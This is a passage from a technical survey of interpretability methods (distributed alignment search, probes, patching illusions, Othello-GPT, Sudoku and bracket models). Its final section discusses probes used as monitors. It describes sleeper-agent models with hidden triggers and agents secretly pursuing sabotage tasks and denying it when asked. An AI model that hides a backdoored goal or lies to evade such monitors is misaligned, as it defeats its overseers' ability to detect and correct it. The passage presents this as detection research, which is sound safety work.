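Unlike a probe, DAS learns from what later layers do with the state, but its training favors any direction that changes the output, regardless of why the output changes.

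In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared the two methods on 29 grammatical tasks and nine Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each method on 400 examples, then patched along the resulting direction on 100 others and measured the change in log odds. For the overall score, they took the result at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers.

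A control task adapted from Hewitt and Liang's work on probes tests whether distributed alignment search (DAS) succeeds merely because it is flexible. The control replaces the two answers with arbitrary words, so the patch has to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. It can exceed the effect on the real task because the effect on the control is sometimes negative.

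| Model size | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: class means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Random directions scored at most 0.05, so swapping along a probe's direction does change the output. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it multiplied the odds of the source's answer by a typical factor of about 39, compared with about 46,000 for the DAS direction. Most of DAS's advantage disappears once the control task is taken into account, and in the larger models the probe then does better. DAS even found an effect in a model with random starting weights, which had not yet learned any grammar.

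The comparison between probes and class means is less secure. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixes up the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After the error is corrected, both methods have nearly as large an effect on those tasks as copying the whole state. DAS still has a larger effect than copying the whole state on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they reran.

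### A direction that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can succeed through a route the network doesn't normally use. This requires two perpendicular directions. The two inputs differ along the disconnected direction u, but that difference doesn't affect any later component. A difference along the dormant direction v would affect later components, but the inputs don't differ there.

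Now patch along the mixture (u + v)/√2. If the states differ by δ along u, the formula gives

h + ½δ (u + v).

The patch uses the difference between the inputs along u to change the activation along v as well. The change along v affects the output, but the change along u doesn't, because nothing in the model uses it. Patching along u alone or v alone would have no effect.

The running example contains this illusion if reader B is the only reader and the two inputs share the same n. The first coordinate is then disconnected and the second dormant. Patching along (1, −1) lowers reader B's input by 1, but copying the whole state doesn't change it. If n varies independently between the inputs, copying the whole state can change reader B's input, but the average change is still zero. As with steering, a researcher may wrongly conclude from the patch along (1, −1) that the model uses y. DAS trained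 to make reader B's output follow y would learn (1, 1), which raises the input instead.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete prompts like "Anna and Tom met in the park, and Tom handed a ball to" with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Earlier work had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads.

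The researchers trained DAS to find a direction for this signal, once in the activations of the MLP's 3,072 neurons and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix maps its neurons to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the MLP's output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

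| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without the part the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

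Copying the MLP's activations along one direction removed almost half of the preference, while copying all of them slightly strengthened it. In the residual stream, however, copying only the part of the direction that the later heads read and copying the whole state had effects of similar size.

Another explanation for the MLP result is that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because they could still construct an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect such directions in almost every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where updates from earlier layers cannot bypass the patch, and confirming a direction's role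 with further evidence.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They saw these results as discoveries about information that a network spreads over many neurons. Their main technical objection concerns the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction.

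They applied the test to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third entry as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0) as the illusory one, but the third entry fails the test. The network reads only the direction (0, 2, 1), which is not parallel to (0, 0, 1). Removing the unread part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which keeps only 20% of the patch's effect. With x = 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

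The same arithmetic leaves the illusory direction with 40% of its effect, so here the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. This restores the full effect of both directions, because each then becomes the one direction the network reads, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the loss larger. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the illusion in this network.

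Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping activations along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. They regard this as a failure to find anything. A measure based on log odds can fall by half without changing any answers, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so three that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the prediction.

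Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They point out that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, which only finds a way to produce one fixed answer.

The objections weaken the test that removes the disconnected part, but they don't affect the −8% for the whole MLP. Copying all the neurons' activations changes the signal exactly as the other input would, and the preference did not move towards the other name. That result is better evidence than the 46.7% about whether later computation uses the signal in the form the MLP carries it.

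### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and w the gradient of the log odds, meaning how fast z changes as each coordinate of the state changes. To first order, which ignores curvature, copying the whole state changes z by w·Δ. Patching along d changes it by

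e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … = w·Δ.

One part can therefore change the output more than the whole state does only if the other parts together change it in the opposite direction. For reader B in the running example, the parts along (1, −1) and (1, 1) contribute −1 and +1, so the whole state contributes 0.

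The excess can also appear when copying the whole state has an effect. Suppose reader C's score is y+2n, the sum of both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). For two inputs with the same n, Δ = (2, 0), and copying the whole state raises the score by 2. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ raises it by 2.41, and patching the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.41. The halfway direction scores higher than (1, 0), which gives exactly 2, but it isolates y less cleanly. It moves the second coordinate by 0.71, although the two inputs don't differ there.

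For a single pair with an angle θ of less than 90° between w and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

At 45° the factor is 1.21, as for reader C. Just before the output layer, on tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3. Most of the difference between the two states there is irrelevant to the choice between the answers, so there is much that DAS can redirect.

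The measurements fit this account. On a sentiment task, judging film reviews, DAS directions just before the output layer had 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect of changing the input in six models with at most a billion parameters. Across all tasks, the median ratio for each of fourteen models was between 1.64 and 3.00. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, penalising the squared distance from the total effect instead of rewarding the highest possible probability of the source's answer. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS now ended a median of 3.0% away from the total effect, which shows that the excess came from the original objective.

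Inside the network, the effect of patching the whole state at one position is no longer known in advance, so the researchers measured it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" after layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while copying the DAS direction there produced 86%. When they held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect also fell to 9%, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing attention. Across the six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of them, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although the DAS effects there were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total.

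They propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Copy the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the direction that training chose.
3. If the whole state has no effect and the learned direction does, do not take this as evidence that the network uses that place.

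They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed, which takes at most five patched runs per pair and no further training.

The test is limited, as they acknowledge, because it compares the sizes of effects and not the directions. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. If a direction has a larger effect than the whole state, that doesn't prove it is unrelated to the property, only that the extra effect is no additional evidence.

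### Alignment maps without limits

DAS as described so far copies parts of a state along linear directions. If a property has a nonlinear form, like the XOR of two bits, one might pass the state through a nonlinear map, swap a coordinate there and map the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map is unrestricted, patching can confirm nearly any hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers.

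Reader B, which outputs the sign of n and ignores y, shows how. Under a false hypothesis, it first computes v = y·sign(n) and then outputs v·y, which gives the right answer because y·y = 1. Each state can be described by the three numbers v, y and |n|, since n = v·y·|n|. If one swaps in v from another input and maps back to n, the new n has the sign of v·y, so reader B outputs exactly what the hypothesis predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100% and the false algorithm appears confirmed, but the map back to n, not reader B, multiplies v by y.

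The general theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that the inputs are countable, as texts are. Different inputs must also give different states in every layer, a condition transformers satisfy in the idealised case discussed earlier. For every possible output, each layer must have a state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

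In experiments, the maps succeeded even when the last substantive condition, that the model can do the task, was not met. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of name-completion sentences as Makelov and colleagues. They tested the hypothesis that the model tracks the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on held-out examples throughout the training of the largest model, including before it had learned the task. The map also reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

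The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, but the problem also occurs in the experiments. Patching, like probing, requires an assumption about the form of the information, so the old dispute over how complex a probe may be also applies to the map. Restricting the map to be linear makes the result informative, but some false successes remain, as DAS on untrained models shows.

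### States the model would not normally reach

A partly copied state combines numbers from two runs in a way the model might never produce itself. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured the shift for three common methods, including a version of DAS, and each moved the states away from their natural distribution.

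Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it has no effect on later computation and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. These pathways can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism, or change behaviour only on other inputs. Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that doesn't change the output can still invalidate a claim about what an intermediate layer does.

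To reduce the shift, they added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. They regard it as a first step because it reduces all shifts, whether or not they are harmful.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that Grant and colleagues ask researchers to state how far their interventions move the states and to test those interventions in different contexts. In its own experiments, the edit was 1.5–3.6% of the state's length at layer depth 3 and 5.3–14.3% at depth 25. Such distances help a reader judge an intervention, but they can't show on their own whether it worked for the right reason.

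The running example has both kinds of mismatch. Patching along (1, −1) gives (n, n−1), which is a natural state for y = +1 and a smaller n, but the patch changes reader B's output when it should not. Patching along (1, 0) gives (n′+1, n), which is almost always unnatural because the coordinates of a natural state differ by exactly 1. Both readers still respond to it correctly.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures on models where they could check how an intervention had worked. They added artificial pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

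On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from a patched state to its nearest natural neighbour ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one in only 21–46% of comparisons, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. DAS, trained with the pathways in place, learned to use them. When a pathway's activity was visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task got most of their effect from that pathway.

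Liu and Chen's own test limits each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test identified most successes that came from the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their usual range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions, so the planted pathways may exaggerate how often this happens in practice. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it had first found and from the directions in which the states vary most, then retrained it on subject–verb agreement at the last token. About 30% of the resulting successes, however, depended on neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates because nobody has yet traced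 the pathways behind them.

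## Othello, Sudoku and bracket models examined claim by claim

Nobody knows in advance which internal variables a large language model needs for a correct computation. Small models trained on games or artificial languages are easier to check, because a short program can compute the needed variables from the input. Researchers have probed and edited models of Othello, Sudoku and nested brackets closely enough to assess all four claims.

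### Othello-GPT: reading the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. The rate was still 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

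The moves determine the board, so in the idealised case the injectivity theorem implies that the state contains the whole board, even in an untrained model. The table gives the share of squares that probes got wrong. The mine/yours result is from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), and the others are from Li and colleagues.

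| Probe | Labels | Untrained model, best layer | Trained model, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then read the board almost perfectly.

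The reason is the XOR problem again. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of a disc is

c = m·s.

If the state holds m and s along separate directions but not their product, a linear probe could identify the empty squares but would get the colour of a filled square right only half the time. Each move adds one disc to the four that start on the board, so about 53% of squares are filled on average over a game. Such a probe would therefore classify about 73% of squares correctly (0.47 + 0.53/2). Nanda and colleagues report 74–75% for linear probes of black and white in nearly every layer, and Li and colleagues' best figure, 79.6%, is not much higher.

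*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared these probes with a more demanding baseline, which uses the player who placed each disc and ignores all later flips. This baseline predicts about 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A linear probe for mine and yours reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Adding the model's state to a linear probe that already had the placement information raised accuracy by 18 points for mine and yours, but not for black and white. A baseline that approximated flips would be harder to beat.

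This comparison is more informative than Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline, which classified only 34–37% of squares correctly, fewer than always answering "empty" would have.

The linear result has held up. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) obtained accuracies of 99.4–99.5% in the last three layers on 1,000 new games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

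### Othello-GPT: tracing the writers

The clearest evidence about writing concerns empty squares. A square stops being empty when someone plays on it, so an attention head only has to copy earlier moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices of the first-layer heads to find what a head writes when it attends to that move. Averaged over the 60 playable squares, the cosine between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square was −0.862. A probe for empty against filled squares was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention sublayer and 98.9% immediately after it. Only the attention update is added between these two points, so this sublayer wrote the information in linear form.

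Working out who owns a filled square takes more computation. Some heads attend only to every second move and so collect the moves of one player. This helps explain why the model uses "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

MLP neurons then appear to apply rules about lines of discs. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such rule. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies regardless of who owns B4 and C4, so the model must combine it with other evidence. The case study suggests that many similar rules together compute the whole board, but leaves this for later work to verify. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* examines rules that detect a run of one player's discs followed by one of the other player's.

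The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes for these flips reached 97% on F1, a score that balances missed flips against false alarms.

For ownership, this evidence comes from attention patterns, weights and individual cases. A stronger test would be to remove the components proposed as writers, rerun the later layers and train a new board probe.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the computation at one position is not trained to help predictions at later positions. The myopic model represented the board much less clearly, so the ordinary model may write part of the board because later positions can reuse it. But myopic training was also less stable and produced a worse player, which could by itself explain the less clear representation.

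### Othello-GPT: changing the board

To test use, Li and colleagues edited the state until their non-linear probe reported a different owner for one chosen square. Each step of the edit was

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L is the cross-entropy between the probe's prediction and the altered board, and α sets the step size. If N moves are legal on the altered board, they compared these with the model's N highest-scoring moves and counted both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single vector along the linear probe's direction, added at each layer they edited. Their results give the average number of errors per position:

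| Change to the board | No edit | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a disc to the other player | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Undo one flip from the latest move | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |
| Change the board in the second half of a game | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues also tested altered boards that no legal game can produce. The edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have relied on memorized games with similar positions.

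The edits are strong evidence that later layers use the board. They made the model predict almost exactly the moves that the rules allow on the altered board, though neither method trained its edit on those moves. Steering along a probe's weights can change the output even when the model doesn't use the property, as reader B showed, but the close match with the legal moves makes that explanation less likely here.

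Neither study shows that the model uses "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours". If the player to move stays the same, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both studies tested the same change.

These interventions also do not show that the probe's direction is the only one that works. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several variants of the game and found that a probe for one variant could steer the board in another nearly as well as the correct probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. The study added the vector at every layer and acknowledges that this may be more intervention than necessary.

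Editing one layer is often not enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after further edits. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. Later layers may still get the original board from other positions, or they may compensate for the edit, as in self-repair.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that use the board state. They trained decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

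The researchers then set to zero the neurons whose rules matched one such pattern, for instance a diagonal line. As a control, they measured the effect of the same removal on positions where a different line made the same move legal. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of target cases and 8% of control cases. The average drop was only twice as large in target cases as in controls (0.062 against 0.031). These neurons are therefore among those that use the board information, but the model has other ways to find the same moves.

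Singh and colleagues also removed the board probe's directions for each square after the sixth layer. A new probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take as evidence that the model has only one linear representation of the board. The figure is surprisingly low because, unless they gave the three classes equal weight, a probe could beat it by always answering "empty". The result would be more convincing if the new probe had at least matched that baseline.

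The model also relies on more than the board to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onward, where applying the output layer to an earlier layer already gave all the legal moves, although probes found the complete board only in a later one. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few empty squares remain. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves as intended in the second half of the game, so the model seems to combine the board with these simpler rules.

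### The Sudoku transformer: constraints instead of cells

A completed Sudoku grid has every digit from 1 to 9 once in each row, column and 3×3 box. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studied an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The transformer solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, and a special marker separates the clues from the solution. Most of the probes read the model's state at this marker.

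The prompt gives the digit and position of each clue, so it determines the starting grid. Yet linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes were perfectly accurate for whether a digit appeared anywhere in a given row, column or box, and for the candidates of an empty cell, which are the digits that its row, column and box still allow.

The geometry suggests how the model forms those candidates. A digit is a candidate only if it is missing from all three regions that contain the cell. If a candidate's direction is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each region, then the directions for two cells should have a cosine of 1/3 when the cells share one region and 2/3 when they share two. The measured cosines were about 0.33 and 0.65.

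A comparison with an untrained model would help show how much of this comes from training. Whether a row contains a 5 is the sum of nine yes-or-no facts, one for each possible placement of a 5 in that row, so a layer that only averages token embeddings could make some of this information linearly decodable.

At the marker, attention must have supplied the information about individual clues, because the marker's embedding is the same in every puzzle. Many middle-layer heads concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes, or on groups of three. They lower the scores of digits already in those regions and raise the scores of missing digits. To test three of these heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over other puzzles and measured the scores of illegal placements:

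| Head | Region it covers | Change in illegal scores there | Change in another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing a head raised the model's output scores for illegal moves in that head's region and slightly lowered them elsewhere. These heads therefore write constraint information that affects the answer. But this doesn't show that they produce the representation the probes read, because the row, column and box probes were already nearly perfect at layer 4, before two of the three heads act, and the ablation measured output scores rather than the probes' accuracy.

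To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took 300 positions and the next step in each, where the solver fills a cell with a digit. They copied three probe directions from the later state into the earlier one, so that the digit already appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the score for placing that digit fell by 24.8 from an average of 16.8. The model's top choice changed in 99.7% of cases.

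The fall in score is better evidence than the changes in top choice. A position often allows several correct next steps, so even a small edit may change which one the model ranks first. The same edit changed the top choice in 95–99% of cases in the earliest layers, before the stable representation forms. A comparison with edits of the same size in random directions would help, and the paper lists its reliance on a single patching method as a limitation.

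Neurons in the last MLP give separate evidence that the model uses the candidates. The researchers found 91 that become active when exactly one candidate remains in a particular cell, and together these cover all 81 cells. Each raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3. Raising all nine scores works because the correct digit already ranks first among them in 98.8% of such cases before the last MLP acts.

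On 1,000 boards with two cells that each had only one candidate left, replacing the activity of the neurons for one cell with its average lowered the score of the correct placement there by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. This shows that later computation depends on the neurons. Together with the patching results, it also makes it likely that the model uses the row, column and box information. A more direct test would patch that information and check whether the right neurons switch on or off.

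### Bracket models: finding the match

A sequence such as ([{}]) is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict such sequences, using 20 to 40 types of bracket. On pairs at least ten positions apart, the models chose the right closing bracket 98–100% of the time.

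The study examined three variables. *Depth* is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. *Distance* is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree formed by the nesting. The *top of the stack* is the latest unclosed bracket, and its type determines which closing bracket is legal.

A probe of the final layer identified the type at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. For depth in the main model, predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67, with an R² of 0.44. In four harder versions, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89.

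The evidence for distance is much weaker. Predicted and true distances had a correlation of 0.35, but R² was −0.17 even on sequences like those in training, so always guessing the average distance would have been more accurate. Rescaling the predictions could raise R² only to the square of the correlation, about 0.12. The distance probe applies a matrix to the difference between two states and measures the length of the result, so it isn't linear in a single state. These results are evidence of only a weak signal, not of linear decodability as defined here, although the paper describes distance as decodable.

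To test use, Sharma and colleagues removed directions found by the probes and compared the damage with removing equally many random directions from the 64-dimensional state. Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. The results for distance in the main model were:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance probe | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
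| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

They also blocked individual attention connections in the second layer. In the harder versions, blocking the connection from a closing bracket's position to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random connection.

Activation patching points to the same step. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket, then restored the original state at the position where the model needed the match. Restoring it before the second attention sublayer had no effect, while restoring it afterwards always recovered the answer. The perfect recovery is automatic, as the paper notes, because everything after that step depends only on the restored state. The lack of effect before it is more informative, because it shows that the information needed for the match had not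 yet reached that position.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend on this attention connection and not on the decoded directions in the residual stream. The evidence that the connection matters is strong, at least for these trained models. One model trained from a different random initialization did the matching in its first layer instead.

However, the depth and distance results don't establish that the model never uses this information. The probes read the final layer, and removing something there can affect only the output layer. By then, the attention head has already found the matching bracket. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had the same limitation.

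The paper's appendix reports an experiment on that earlier computation. The head computes its queries and keys by multiplying the states by its query and key matrices. The researchers multiplied the probe's directions by the same matrices, removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys, and recomputed the attention weights. Attention to the matching bracket, normally about 0.98, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32.

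The paper concludes that the attention mechanism probably uses this geometry. But it reports no random control for this experiment, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream had already lowered accuracy by 0.485. Random directions in the queries and keys might be just as damaging. The probe's directions also come from the final layer and may not mean the same thing in the states that the head reads. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the geometry is unused, but it doesn't prove that the head uses distance.

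The choice of output matters too. Choosing the type of a distant closing bracket doesn't require depth, since the top of the stack determines the answer. But the training sequences had a maximum depth at which the next bracket always closed, and they could end only at depth zero. A model could use depth to predict when a bracket must close or when a sequence can end without affecting the accuracy Sharma and colleagues measured.

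The top-of-stack result is the clearest example of an ablation missing information that the model uses. Removing the probe's direction for the top of the stack also did little damage. But the output layer takes only the residual stream as input, so a model that almost always chooses the right bracket type must have that type in its final state, and the ablation must have left enough of it for the output layer to use. The paper instead interprets the result as a sign that the model uses this information in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream.

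The table gives a verdict for each property in the three kinds of model.

| Model and property | Present | Linearly decodable | Written by | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT: empty squares | Yes | Yes, 98.9% after the first attention sublayer | First-layer attention | Yes |
| Othello-GPT: mine or yours | Yes | Yes, up to 99.6% for the whole board | Attention and MLP neurons, only partly traced | Yes, alongside other routes late in the game |
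| Othello-GPT: black or white | Yes | No better than knowing who placed each disc | No separate writer known | No evidence beyond mine or yours |
| Sudoku: digits in each row, column and box | Yes | Yes, perfect in the middle layers | Attention, but the exact heads are uncertain | Probably |
| Sudoku: digit in each cell | Yes | Partly, about 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brackets: type at the top of the stack | Yes | Yes, 100% | Second-layer attention in most runs | Yes |
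| Brackets: depth | Yes | Partly, R² of 0.44–0.89 | Not tested | No sign of use in choosing the bracket type; other uses untested |
| Brackets: distance | Weak evidence | Not shown, R² of −0.17 | Not tested | Little sign of use by the output layer; possibly used to compute attention |

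## Which claim a monitor, an edit or an explanation needs

Few models will be examined as thoroughly as Othello-GPT, and many purposes don't require it. A monitor that flags lies needs a property that remains decodable on new data. An edit needs a property that later layers use. A claim about where a model computes something needs evidence of where the result is written to the residual stream. Saying that a model "represents" or "knows" something arguably requires showing both that the information is present and that the model uses it.

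### Monitors

A monitor only needs its probe to predict accurately. If the probe reliably raises an alarm when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, it doesn't matter whether later layers read the direction the probe uses, or whether the probe responds to the attack or to something that always accompanies one. In the running example, where the state is (y+n, n), a linear probe identifies y without error even if the only reader is B, which ignores y.

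Barez and colleagues describe such a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their probe was the difference between the model's average state after the answer "yes" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and its average state after "no". The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet its AUROC was over 0.99. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random triggered input above a random normal one, so chance is 0.5. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input produce such different states that many directions separate them. If so, the probe is a poor explanation even though it detects triggered inputs well.

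Probes also require little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's account of misuse probes for its own models, points out that the monitored model already computes the activations, so the only added computation is running the probe.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements a model believes are false. Most of their 163,016 training transcripts contain either a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript or an honest counterpart to such a statement, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the replies "No" and "Yes".

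The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run. The probes had some advantage because the hidden instruction was in the agent's system prompt, which influences the states the probes read but wasn't shown to the text monitors. But detecting the instruction alone would not give a perfect score, because steps before the sabotage began counted as honest.

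The most flexible of these probes is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once. Its success doesn't show that a linear probe could detect falsehood from a single state, but monitoring doesn't require the probe to be linear or limited to one state.

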